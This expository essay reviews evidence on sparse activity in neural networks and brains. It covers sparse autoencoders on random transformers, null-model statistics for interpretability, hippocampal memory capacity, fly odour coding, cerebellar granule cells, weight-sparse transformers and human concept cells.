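Standard language model training rewards good predictions and, unlike the sparse coding objective, has no penalty on activity, yet activity becomes sparse anyway. The best-known demonstration is *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (2022), by Zonglin Li, Chong You and colleagues. They studied transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, and counted the neurons with an output above zero after ReLU. On average, 3.0 percent were active per token in T5-Base, a language model, and 6.3 percent per image patch in ViT-B16, an image model. Training caused this sparseness, since about half the neurons are active in an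 untrained network, where random sums are positive about half the time.

But activity can become sparse without meaningful data. Li and colleagues found that it also did so when they trained networks on images with random labels or on random inputs. A network might still learn something about images while memorizing random labels, but random inputs have no meaningful parts, so in that case the sparseness must come from the architecture and the training process.

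Those percentages come from older models. In current models without ReLU, counting exact zeros would show almost no sparseness. The test by Tigges and colleagues, which kept only the strongest activations, shows that activity is also concentrated in at least one such model, but it doesn't explain why. Repeating the random-input experiment on such a model would help separate the effect of the data from that of training.

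### Autoencoders trained on random networks

An SAE's latents are sparse by design, so researchers who want to show that it has found real structure rely on other scores, especially how well a person or a language model can describe what each latent responds to. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested whether an SAE can score well on a model that has learned nothing.

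They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs with 32 active latents per token on the ordinary trained models and on several altered versions:

- In two versions they replaced the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights. One of these kept the trained token embeddings, which are the vectors that represent each token at the input, and the other randomized them too.
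- Another was the original model before any training.
- As a control, they kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, so that no word had a consistent representation.

Heap and colleagues scored 100 latents from each SAE. For each latent, a language model read passages in which the latent was active and wrote a description. The model was then given passages with certain tokens marked and judged from the description whether the latent was active on those tokens.

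In the largest model, the scores of the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the control was close to chance. The SAEs also reconstructed the activations of random and trained models about equally well in many settings. (Another standard check is how well the model predicts text when it runs on the SAE's reconstruction. That is no use here, since a random model can't predict text in the first place.)

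Random networks probably produce interpretable latents mainly because they still receive a consistent vector for each token, as one commenter explains in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update*. An SAE can therefore learn one latent for "span" and another for "file". A description such as "active on the word *span*" is about the easiest kind to write and check. The commenter noticed that the sample latents Heap and colleagues printed for random networks were all of this kind.

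Heap and colleagues also used small simulations to show how sparse structure can survive random weights. Suppose a list of activations **x** is a mixture of underlying features **z**, of which only a few are large at any one time:

$$\mathbf{x} = D\mathbf{z} + \text{noise}, \qquad W\mathbf{x} = (WD)\mathbf{z} + W\,\text{noise}$$

Multiplying by any matrix *W*, random or trained, changes the directions of the features from *D* to *WD* but leaves **z** unchanged. If language is already made of things that seldom occur, such as particular words and topics, a random layer preserves that structure. In further simulations, random two-layer networks also seemed to add sparseness, even when the input was Gaussian noise. Heap and colleagues leave open whether inherited or added sparseness matters more in real transformers.

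### Tests on which trained models stand out

Heap and colleagues did find a measure that separated trained models from random ones. For each latent, they calculated the entropy of its activity over tokens, which is 0 if the latent is active on only one token and rises as the activity spreads over more. In trained models, entropy increased from layer to layer, which would be expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In random models, it tended to be lower and did not increase with depth.

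Entropy is only a rough measure of abstractness. The control had high entropy throughout, because a latent that responds to noise is active on many different tokens. A latent is a good candidate for an abstract feature only if it has high entropy and someone can still describe it accurately. Counting single-token latents would be a simpler check. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity* analyzes 3.5 million features from five models and reports that such features are concentrated in the first layer.

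The gap between random and trained models is clearer when the models are small. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE on a one-layer transformer with random weights. They found many single-token latents, and others that were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognizable contexts such as code. They could make little sense of any except the single-token ones, and automated scores also distinguished the random model from the trained one. Heap and colleagues likewise found that random models scored relatively low at 70 million parameters and came closer to trained ones as size increased.

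The widest gap comes from chess. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) studied an eight-layer transformer trained on the written moves of 16 million human games. The model predicts a legal move 99.8 percent of the time. Its input doesn't include the board, so it has to work out the position from the moves. Karvonen and colleagues could therefore list in advance 768 properties (12 kinds of piece on 64 squares) that a good SAE should find, such as "there is a white knight on f3".

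They used two scores, coverage and board reconstruction. For coverage, they took the latent that best detects each property, rated its accuracy from 0 to 1, and averaged the ratings. For board reconstruction, they picked latents that were right at least 95 percent of the time in 1,000 games and used them to rebuild the positions in 1,000 other games.

| Chess model | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
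|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 |

The 0.85 slightly overstates how well the latents track the game. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the same method reaches 0.52 at the model's first layer, where other tests find little information about the board, if pieces on their starting squares count. Many pieces stay where they started, so a latent can be right about them without tracking the game. The difference from the random model is still huge.

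Heap and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the data. Language consists of rare and meaningful things, while a useful chess concept need not be rare. I think the scoring matters at least as much. An automated interpretability score is high for any latent with a consistent description, including "active on this token". Karvonen and colleagues instead tested for something a model has to compute, so a latent that just recognizes a token will rarely pass. But their scores depend on the researchers' own list of concepts, so a latent for a chess concept missing from the list would not count.

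### Autoencoders with random parts

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the trained language model and randomized parts of the SAE instead. An SAE's encoder determines how active each latent is, and its decoder contains the directions that the SAE adds up. The paper compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions. In the first, the decoder's directions stayed fixed at random values. In the second, the directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). In the third, the encoder's weights stayed random, and training could change only the activation threshold and the decoder.

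The table averages results from three training runs on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents and about 160 active per token. Explained variance is the share of variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. Probing is the accuracy of predicting a concept, such as whether a review is positive, from the single best latent. Guessing at random would score 0.5. Editing tests whether swapping latents can change one fact about a subject, such as which country Paris is in, without changing other facts.

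| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder close to random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No single baseline tested by Korznikov and colleagues matches fully trained SAEs on everything. They summarize the baselines as matching, with scores of 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing, but these scores come from two different baselines. The interpretability and editing scores come from the version with directions close to their random start, and the probing score comes from the version with a fixed decoder. Across three layers in two models, the full SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

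The closest match, on interpretability, is also less surprising because the score depends only on when a latent is active. The encoder determines this, and it was trained in the version that nearly matched the full SAE. When the encoder was random, only about 30 percent of latents scored above 0.7.

A cosine similarity limit of 0.8 also lets a direction combine 0.8 of its random starting point with 0.6 of any perpendicular direction, so it can still point fairly well towards a real feature. This is only part of the explanation, because tightening the limit to 0.95 reduces the learned part to about 0.31, yet probing still scored 0.64 and editing 0.68.

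The editing score has a different weakness. It averages whether the intended fact changed and whether the other facts stayed the same, so an edit that does nothing should get about half the maximum score. One baseline on Llama 3 8B failed completely, with zero explained variance and probing exactly at chance. Its editing score was still 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the full SAE, so near-equal editing scores on that model are almost uninformative.

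All this supports Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that the usual metrics are not enough to establish that an SAE has found meaningful features. They say they are criticizing the metrics, not SAEs in general.

Their other experiment uses synthetic data, so the true features are known. They created 3,200 random feature directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 features active in each sample, and gave each SAE 3,200 latents and the correct number of active ones. When all features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67 percent of the variance but found almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, found 3 of the 3,200. The fourth design, plain TopK, found 99.9 percent of them.

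They then made some features far more common than others, which is closer to real data. All four designs explained 71 percent of the variance. TopK found 43 percent of the features and the other three found 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them among the most common. This is partly because of how they generated the data. By my calculation, the most common 8 percent of features account for about 55 percent of all feature activity, so an SAE can get most of the way to a good reconstruction while missing the great majority of features.

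TopK's success on the invented data didn't carry over to real activations, where partly random versions of it again performed almost as well as the full version. The invented data also left out correlations between features, which Korznikov and colleagues expect to make the task harder. In a follow-up test with more realistic correlations, TopK was still the best of the four but no longer near-perfect.

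### The dead salmon and null models

In 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found voxels whose activity appeared related to the task because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. If an analysis tests 50,000 voxels and allows one false alarm per 1,000, about 50 voxels will appear active by chance. Correcting for the number of tests removes the effect.

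*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses the term "dead salmon" for any case in which a full analysis produces an explanation for a system that has no relevant mechanism. SAEs trained on random transformers are one example. This case is harder than the original salmon study because the scores are far above chance, which is the wrong baseline here, and no correction for multiple comparisons would remove them.

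The proposed remedy is to compare with a null model, a system in which the claimed structure is known to be absent. The researcher chooses a score, such as the accuracy of a probe (a simple classifier trained on the activations), and calculates it for the trained network. The researcher then builds *B* randomized networks, applies exactly the same method to each, and calculates

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of null models that score at least as high}}{B + 1}$$

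If none of 20 null models does as well as the trained network, *p* is 1/21, or about 0.048. With 100 null models, the lowest possible *p* is about 0.01.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tries this on three claims about what language models represent, with 100 null models each:

- **Sentiment.** Probes on BERT, an older language model, could tell positive from negative film reviews at every layer, well above chance. But no layer was significantly better than the same layer in randomized copies, although the later layers came closer.
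- **Word class.** Probes could also tell nouns from verbs and so on throughout BERT. Only the middle layers beat the randomized copies.
- **Geography.** Probes on a small Pythia model predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The token embeddings alone explained about 45 percent of the variation. After the embeddings had passed through random layers, this was still about 38 percent at the end. The trained layers were clearly better than random ones only towards the end of the model.

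The test measures what training added, so a layer can fail it and still contain the information. The outer layers of BERT, for example, do contain word class, because much of it is already in the token embeddings and survives passing through random layers. The test can also still produce false positives, although the paper suggests that fully random null models eliminate them. With a cutoff of 5 percent, up to one random network in 20 will pass, and testing many layers brings back the multiple comparisons problem.

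The choice of null model matters a great deal, because each one keeps some things the same and changes others.

| Comparison | What it keeps | What a difference from it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Random filters | The images | The real filters add sparseness beyond what the images supply |
| Training on random inputs | Architecture and training method | Structure in the data affects sparseness |
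| Fully random weights | Architecture and text | Training added something |
| Random layers, trained embeddings | Also the token vectors | The layers added something to the token vectors |
| SAE with a random encoder | The trained model | It matters that the SAE learned when to activate each latent |
| Shuffled labels | Activations and fitting method | The result isn't just a product of flexible fitting |
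| Random direction with typical statistics | The trained model and the spread of its activations | The chosen direction matters more than an ordinary one |

*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) uses the last two together because a result can pass one and fail the other. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) compares small language models with recordings from human brains and uses random-weight models as a reference for what training adds. Its main question is whether the kind of training text matters, so it compares a model trained on stories with one trained on code. A random network would be a poor comparison for that question because it differs from both models in everything that training changes.

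Some people attribute the failures mainly to particular methods rather than to statistics, and expect better methods to fix them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that most of the fixes so far, such as random baselines and limits on how flexible a probe can be, are themselves statistical controls. That seems right, though it leaves open how much the failures should count against SAEs. In the forum thread about Heap and colleagues' results, one commenter blamed the evaluation methods and would bet that good latents from real models are much better than those from random ones. The chess results support that prediction, at least for chess.

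The paper exempts exploratory work, which aims to find hypotheses rather than test them. Compute is another practical limit. Rotating the activations or shuffling the labels takes very little, but a null model for an SAE usually requires training another SAE. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one GPU for each of theirs, so 20 null models would take about 240 hours for a single layer of a small model. They instead recommend using three restricted baselines, with several training runs where possible, and interpreting the gap on each metric separately.

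## What sparseness establishes by itself

A few conclusions follow from sparse activity alone, whatever causes it. They concern what a silent unit contributes, how many patterns a memory can store, and how much the patterns for different inputs overlap. Each holds only under conditions that real brains and networks often don't meet.

### Units at exactly zero

A layer of neurons in a transformer adds this sum to the model's running state:

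$$\mathbf{y} = \sum_i a_i\,\mathbf{v}_i$$

Here *a*ᵢ is the activation of neuron *i* and **v**ᵢ is its fixed output vector. If *a*ᵢ is already exactly zero, setting it to zero leaves **y** unchanged, so every later layer receives the same input as before. Zeroing the 12 French neurons in the invented model would therefore not change its output on a Spanish text if those neurons stayed at exactly zero throughout.

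*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) presents a small language model in which this argument applies to nearly every neuron. Each of its five layers has 8,192 neurons, and a TopK rule leaves 8 of them active on each token. Zeroing the other 8,184 in every layer would change nothing on that token.

The French neurons have to be silent throughout the text because a transformer's attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, so a neuron that is silent on the current token may have affected the prediction through an earlier one. The guarantee also no longer holds if something else in the network changes. For example, if a researcher removes an active neuron from layer 1, layer 2 receives a different input, and previously silent neurons there may become active.

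The argument fails for smooth activation functions. GELU, a common one, turns a sum of 2 into 1.95, −1 into −0.16 and −3 into −0.004. One output that small hardly matters, but there can be thousands of them. If 8,000 neurons each add a vector of length 0.1, their total has length about 9 if the vectors point in random directions and 800 if they all point the same way. Tigges and colleagues therefore needed an experiment to find out whether a model can do without its nearly inactive neurons.

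The argument also fails if the researcher replaces an activation with its average over many inputs, another common kind of ablation. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on 1 percent of tokens and zero on the rest, so its average is 0.1. On a token where it is silent, zeroing it changes nothing, but inserting the average adds 0.1**v**ᵢ to the layer's output. Ablation with the average tests whether it matters that the neuron's activation differs from its average, and silence can matter in that sense. For example, the silence of a neuron that promotes French words may be part of why the model is writing Spanish.

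In a brain, keeping a silent cell silent should also change little at that moment, but the cell's silence may still matter. Many neurons fire at a steady baseline rate, so a pause can be a signal, and it can even excite other cells. *Cerebellar granule cells acquire a widespread predictive feedback signal during motor learning* (Giovannucci, Badura and colleagues, 2017) describes such a pathway in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement. Its Golgi cells inhibit its granule cells, so the granule cells become more active when something quiets the Golgi cells. A researcher who looked only for active cells would miss the Golgi cells whose silence caused the response. It is also hard to establish that a cell is silent, since calcium imaging can miss single spikes and some neurons pass on signals without spiking.

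### How many patterns a memory can store

An autoassociative memory is a network that can recall a whole pattern of activity from part of it. Its units connect to one another, and storing a pattern strengthens the connections between units that are active together. When a cue later activates some of those units, the strengthened connections activate the rest. In *A quantitative theory of the functions of the hippocampal CA3 network*, Rolls (2013) argues that CA3, part of the hippocampus, stores memories of events this way.

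Stored patterns interfere with one another when they share units. In a network of 10,000 units, two random patterns with 1,000 active units each have about 100 in common, while two patterns with 100 active units have about one. Treves and Rolls (1991), in *What determines the capacity of autoassociative memories in the brain?*, worked out what this means for storage. For sparse patterns, the largest number that the network can still retrieve is roughly

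$$p_{\max} \approx \frac{k\,C}{a\,\ln(1/a)}$$

where *a* is the active fraction, *C* is the number of modifiable connections that each unit receives from the others, and *k* is a constant of about 0.2 to 0.3. A CA3 cell in a rat receives about 12,000 such connections. With 2 percent of cells active, Rolls estimates a capacity of about 36,000 patterns.

Sparser patterns also contain less information, because there are fewer ways to choose a small set of active units. The table shows both effects for patterns in which each unit is either on or off.

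| Active fraction *a* | 1/(*a* ln(1/*a*)) | Most information per unit in one pattern (bits) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.3 | 0.47 | 2.0 |
| 0.02 | 12.8 | 0.14 | 1.8 |
| 0.01 | 21.7 | 0.08 | 1.8 |

Lowering *a* from 0.1 to 0.01 lets a memory store five times as many patterns, but reduces the information in each by a factor of nearly six. The total information hardly changes, which is consistent with Treves and Rolls' finding that the information stored per connection depends only weakly on *a*.

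The formula assumes that the patterns are unrelated. Kropff and Treves (2007) point out in *Uninformative memories will prevail* that standard models of this type seem unable to store correlated patterns. They solve this by changing the learning rule to give each neuron a threshold that depends on how many patterns it takes part in. The active fraction alone doesn't show whether patterns are correlated. In case B from the section on measurement, *a* was 0.1, but every input activated the same unit, so there was only one pattern to store. The high pseudosparseness of monkey cortex is a reason to be cautious about applying the formula there, at least until someone has separated shared baselines from shared responses.

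Even when the condition holds, the formula only gives the capacity of a network that already works as an autoassociative memory. Sparse activity in a brain area is not evidence that the area works this way. Sparseness is also not the only way to get a large capacity. Spanne and Jörntell (2015), in *Questioning the role of sparse coding in the brain*, argue that inhibitory cells and silent synapses (connections that currently transmit nothing) can provide the learning speed and capacity that others had credited to sparse coding alone.

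### Separating similar odours

Low overlap should also help an animal tell similar things apart, and the best test of this comes from fruit flies. Many of the neurons that carry odour information into a fly's brain respond to most odours. These neurons send signals to about 2,000 Kenyon cells in a structure called the mushroom body, and only 5 to 10 percent of the Kenyon cells respond to any one odour. Flies store most of what they learn about odours at the outputs of these cells.

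If each odour activated a random 5 percent of the Kenyon cells, two odours would share about 5 of their 100 cells. At 30 percent, they would share about 180 of their 600 cells. When a fly learns to avoid one odour, the changes at the shared cells also affect its response to the other, so more overlap should make the fly more likely to confuse the two.

Lin, Bygrave and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Sparse, Decorrelated Odor Coding in the Mushroom Body Enhances Learned Odor Discrimination* by making the code less sparse. On each side of the brain, a single neuron called APL collects signals from the Kenyon cells and inhibits them. They used a protein that stops a neuron from sending signals when the fly is warm. Their genetic method put this protein into both APL neurons in some flies and neither in others, largely by chance, so they could compare flies that were otherwise genetically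 the same. They tested 694 flies individually, some at 21°C and some at 32°C, then dissected each one to see which group it belonged to.

Blocking APL generally made more Kenyon cells respond and the patterns for different odours more alike. In the behavioural test, a fly received electric shocks while it smelled one odour. Five minutes later it could choose between that odour and another.

| Odours to tell apart | Effect of blocking APL on Kenyon cells | Effect on learned discrimination |
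|---|---|---|
| Two mixtures of the same two chemicals, in ratios of 4:1 and 1:4 | Both responses less sparse, and more alike | Worse |
| The 4:1 mixture and an unrelated chemical | Response to the mixture less sparse, but the two no more alike | None |

The response to the 4:1 mixture became less sparse in both tests, but the flies had trouble only when its overlap with the response to the other odour rose. Lin and colleagues conclude that sparseness helps only to the extent that it reduces overlap.

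They acknowledge that blocking APL's output might have harmed discrimination in some other way. A general problem with learning is unlikely, since the flies learned to avoid the mixture when the alternative was a very different odour. A decisive test would require switching on arbitrary sets of Kenyon cells and varying their size and overlap, which wasn't possible at the time. When they instead reduced APL's production of its inhibitory transmitter, population sparseness didn't change, and preliminary tests showed no impairment in discriminating the two mixtures. That fits their explanation, but a treatment with so little effect on the cells wouldn't be expected to do much under other explanations either.

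A sparse code does not guarantee low overlap for any particular pair of inputs. *Effects of stochastic coding on olfactory discrimination in flies and mice* (2023) found that some cells respond to an odour on nearly every trial and others only occasionally. Similar odours activate overlapping sets of reliable cells, so these cells do little to tell the odours apart. The sets of unreliable cells overlap less and can distinguish the odours, but in the study's model an animal needs many training trials to benefit from them.

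### The cost to generalization

Using one Kenyon cell per odour would be the best code for telling odours apart, but *Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body*, a 2024 review, gives several reasons why it would work badly overall. A fly could represent only about 2,000 odours, and it would miss an odour whenever that one cell failed to respond. It also has to recognise the same odour across encounters, and natural odours are mixtures that vary. Some overlap between the cells that respond to different odours is therefore useful, because it lets the fly apply what it learned about one mixture to a similar one.

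Spanne and Jörntell consider this loss of generalization the most serious drawback of sparse coding. Omri Barak, Mattia Rigotti and Stefano Fusi analysed the trade-off in 2013, using model neurons that combine several sources of information through random connections. The fraction of inputs that a neuron responded to controlled the balance between telling similar inputs apart and responding consistently to noisy versions of the same input. In the realistic cases they examined, the best fraction was close to 0.1.

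A neuron's firing threshold can determine which inputs sparse coding merges and which it separates. *Network architecture underlying maximal separation of neuronal representations* (2013) uses a model based on the locust's odour system to compare the distances between patterns before and after they reach the Kenyon cells, with each distance measured as a share of the largest possible. In the model, patterns that start close together end up closer, and patterns that start far apart end up further apart. Changing the threshold shifts the starting distance that divides these two groups.

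### Dense activity in the cerebellum

Theorists once expected the cerebellum to be a clear example of sparse coding. Its granule cells make up about half of the brain's neurons. In cats, each Purkinje cell (the output cell of the cerebellar cortex) receives input from about 200,000 granule cells, which receive theirs from only about 7,000 fibres. David Marr in 1969 and James Albus in 1971 proposed that this expansion turns similar situations into very different patterns of granule cell activity, so that Purkinje cells can learn a separate response to each. In their theories, a granule cell fires rarely and largely independently of the others. One speculative estimate was that about 1 percent of granule cells are active at a time.

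Researchers couldn't check this until they could image many granule cells in awake animals. Giovannucci and colleagues did so in mice that felt a puff of air near the eye shortly after a flash of light or a weak puff on the whiskers. Over several days, the mice learned to blink before the eye puff arrived. By the end, 64 percent of the imaged granule cells carried a signal related to the learned blink. The imaging software recognized only about 31 percent of the granule cells in view, but even if none of the others carried the signal, the share would still be about a fifth. The cells were also highly redundant. The sum of the information in each cell was a median of 12 times the information in the whole group.

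The 64 percent is the share of cells whose activity followed the blink from trial to trial, whereas the 1 percent is the share active in a given situation. Although the figures measure different things, widespread and redundant signals are hard to reconcile with cells that fire rarely and independently. In *Population-scale organization of cerebellar granule neuron signaling during a visuomotor behavior*, Sylvester, Lee and colleagues (2017) also found that a significant fraction of zebrafish granule cells responded at any given time, though the responses varied a good deal between cells.

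The dispute continues. *Recent advances in understanding the mechanisms of cerebellar granule cell development*, a 2018 review, cites results from three laboratories as evidence against the classic prediction, but also mentions some evidence for sparse coding. *What Can We Learn from Synaptic Connectivity Maps about Cerebellar Internal Models?* (2022) suggests that anatomical, physiological and technical factors may explain the apparent conflict.

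Another possibility is that both animals have a suitable code for what they need to learn. Xie, Muscinelli and colleagues (2023), in *Task-dependent optimal representations for cerebellar learning*, modeled a large layer of neurons with responses

$$\mathbf{h} = \max(0,\; J\mathbf{x} - \theta)$$

where **x** describes the situation, *J* is a set of random weights and θ is a threshold. Raising θ makes activity sparser. A single output unit then learned from **h**, and they varied θ to find the best active fraction for each task.

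The model sorted random inputs into two categories best when fewer than 10 percent of its neurons were active. It often did best with far more active when the output had to change smoothly with the input, as in predicting how a limb will move. Similar inputs then need similar outputs, so overlap between the sets of neurons they activate helps the model generalize. The difference between the tasks was largest when there were few training examples. This would explain why Kenyon cells, which have to keep odours apart, are sparsely active and why granule cells involved in movement need not be. But the model only shows what would work well, so it can't establish why either system developed as it did.

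### Sparse connections

Sparse connections limit which units can directly affect which others, while sparse activity only determines which of those effects are absent on a given input. If unit *i* is silent on one input, it has no effect on other units for that input but may have a large effect on the next. If the weight from *i* to *j* is zero, *i* cannot affect *j* directly on any input. It may still affect *j* through other units, since if every unit connects to 10 others, each can reach up to 1,000 units in three steps.

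In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained language models with very few connections. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, leaving about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They also limited activity, but much less strictly, allowing about one in four activations to be nonzero wherever they applied the limit.

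They then looked for circuits, small sets of units and connections that are enough for a particular task. For each of 20 simple tasks in Python code, they removed as many units as they could while keeping performance at a set level. They removed a unit by fixing it at its average activity. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary "dense" model that predicted text equally well. Removing only a circuit's units severely damaged performance.

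One circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One early neuron detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes single from double. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string. The circuit uses nine of the 41 connections between its main components and the rest of the network.

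A second circuit, which tracks how deeply lists are nested, provided a better test of whether the researchers understood the mechanism. The circuit averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, so they predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. This happened even with the whole model running, and very long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability.

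These results depended on interventions, but sparse connections made the circuits small enough to study. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the approach to single weights and finds a substantial fraction of the nonzero ones interpretable, far more than in dense models. However, a single weight can take part in many circuits. Gao and colleagues also found that concepts were spread over several units in harder tasks. Their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability.

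Korznikov and colleagues built a model with few active neurons but ordinary dense weights, and trained it on simple children's stories. They then extracted circuits for 16 prompts where the model already predicted the next word with high probability. For each prompt, they ranked neurons by their effect on that probability, added them to a circuit step by step, and zeroed all the neurons outside it. The model gave "eat" a probability of 98 percent after "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", and 11 neurons were enough to restore 95 percent of that probability. Fifteen of the 16 prompts reached that level with 50 neurons or fewer, with a median of 12.

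The dozen neurons that were sufficient are far fewer than those that were active. With 8 neurons active per token in each of five layers, a ten-token prompt can involve 400 activations. Sparse activity rules out neurons that are silent throughout the prompt, but ablations were needed to find the dozen among the rest. Neurons can also be sufficient without being necessary. For a prompt ending in "looked in the", three neurons restored 96 percent of the probability of "mirror", but removing them left about 90 percent of it, which suggests redundant pathways.

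Knowing that activity is a sparse sum isn't enough to recover its parts, either. In this model, every layer's output is a sum of at most 8 vectors from a fixed set of 8,192, which is what an SAE assumes. Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE with 8,192 latents and 8 active per token on one layer's output. The SAE's closest match to each true vector had an average cosine similarity of only 0.47. A transcoder, a similar network that learns to predict the layer's output from its input, reached 0.71.

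## Selective units and what they stand for

A unit stands for one thing if it responds to nearly every instance of that thing and to hardly anything else. As with the French neurons, the hard part is ruling out responses to things the researcher never tested. Brains and language models both have units that seem to meet this definition, but researchers disagree about how to describe them.

### Concept cells in the human brain

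The best-known selective cells are in the medial temporal lobe, a region deep in the brain that includes the hippocampus and supports memory for facts and events. Researchers can record there in some patients with drug-resistant epilepsy, whose doctors implant electrodes for days or weeks to find where the seizures start. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014) describes the procedure. Thin wires at the tip of an electrode pick up spikes from several nearby cells, and software separates the cells by the shapes of their spikes. The patient sees about 100 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and relatives, six times each.

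In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* that 132 of 993 units responded to at least one picture. Some of these units were single cells, and others were small groups of cells that the software couldn't separate. One cell responded to seven different pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston but to none of 80 pictures of other people, places and animals.

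Such "concept cells" don't seem to depend on visual details. They respond to pictures of a person that differ in pose, clothes and background, and also to the person's written or spoken name. When a picture flashes very briefly, they respond only if the patient recognizes it. Researchers could tell from the cells' firing which person the patient was looking at, but usually not which picture of that person.

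The responses are also rare. Rey and colleagues report that a cell responds, on average, to 1 to 3 percent of the pictures. In a session with 12 pictures, one cell that responded to Stonehenge produced 45 percent of its spikes during the Stonehenge trials, compared with the roughly 8 percent expected from a cell with no preference. The preference was strong, though more than half of the spikes came at other times.

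### What 90 pictures can show

Suppose that every cell responds to 0.5 percent of all the items a person knows, and that a researcher tests it on 90 of them at random. If *a* is the share of items that a cell responds to and *n* is the number of pictures, the chances of no response and of exactly one are

$$P(0) = (1-a)^n, \qquad P(1) = n\,a\,(1-a)^{n-1}$$

Suppose each cell responds to a fraction *a* = 0.005 of all items, and a researcher shows a person *n* = 90 pictures. Then 64 percent of cells respond to none of the pictures, 29 percent respond to exactly one and 7.5 percent respond to two or more. The researcher will naturally study the 36 percent that responded, and 79 percent of those seem tuned to a single item. But if the person knows 20,000 items, each of these cells would respond to about 100 of them.

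The same selection makes the response rate look too high. The average responding cell in this example responds to 1.24 of the 90 pictures, or 1.4 percent, nearly three times its true rate. A measured average of 1 to 3 percent among responding cells is therefore compatible with a true rate well below 1 percent.

In *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, Stephen Waydo and colleagues (2006) estimated that a cell responds to about 0.5 percent of items, based on the number of cells that responded and the number of pictures that drew a response. If an adult can recognize 10,000 to 30,000 things, each cell would respond to about 50 to 150 of them.

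Rey and colleagues treat these figures as upper bounds because the researchers chose pictures that mattered to the patient, which are more likely to draw a response than random ones, and because a half-hour session will miss cells that respond to very little. Rey and colleagues also say that fewer than a million of the region's billion or so cells represent any one concept. This doesn't quite fit the other estimate, because average population sparseness and average lifetime sparseness have to match, and 0.5 percent of a billion is 5 million.

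Cells probably also differ a good deal in the share of items they respond to. If they all responded to 0.5 percent of items, about 36 percent of units in the 2005 recordings should have responded to at least one item, but only 13 percent did. A strict criterion for what counts as a response could explain part of the gap.

The Aniston cell did not respond to 80 other pictures, but it could still respond to hundreds of other items. A cell that responded to 3.7 percent of items would show no response to 80 random ones about 5 percent of the time, so by the usual standard the result rules out only rates higher than that. In a stock of 20,000 items, 3.7 percent is 740. To have a 95 percent chance of detecting that a cell responds to just ten other items, a researcher would need to show about 5,200 pictures, which would take around 26 hours at the usual pace.

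A group of such cells can still identify a person very well, and so can stand for that person even though no single cell does. One cell that responds to 100 of 20,000 items narrows the possibilities to 100. If a second cell also responds to Aniston and its other items are unrelated to the first cell's, the two will share only about 0.5 other items on average. With a third cell, that average falls to about 0.0025.

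The calculation assumes that a cell's items are unrelated, and they often aren't. One cell responded to both Aniston and Lisa Kudrow, who starred in *Friends*, another to both the Leaning Tower of Pisa and the Eiffel Tower, and a third to both Luke Skywalker and Yoda. We could describe the first cell as responding to two people or to one series. More pictures of the cast would help decide between these descriptions, but a set of 100 pictures seldom contains many that are closely related to any one item.

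### The dispute over grandmother cells

These recordings revived the idea of the grandmother cell. In *On the Biological Plausibility of Grandmother Cells* (2009), the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers argued that neuroscientists had dismissed the idea too quickly. Many psychological models are "localist", meaning they have a separate unit for each word or object. Bowers thought findings such as the Aniston cell fitted these models at least as well as they fitted models in which every unit helps represent many things.

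His version of a grandmother cell can have many copies, so losing one cell doesn't erase the memory of one's grandmother. A cell can also respond to more than one thing. In localist models of reading, the unit for "dog" becomes weakly active in response to "dot" because the words share letters, but it is still the unit for "dog". A cell's responses to other items therefore don't refute the theory.

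David Plaut and James McClelland replied in 2010 that Bowers had too narrow a view of distributed models, which can also contain highly selective units. Their main objection was that it is hard to specify what a localist unit stands for. If a cell responds strongly to Aniston and weakly to Kudrow, its responses are not enough to establish that it stands for Aniston alone.

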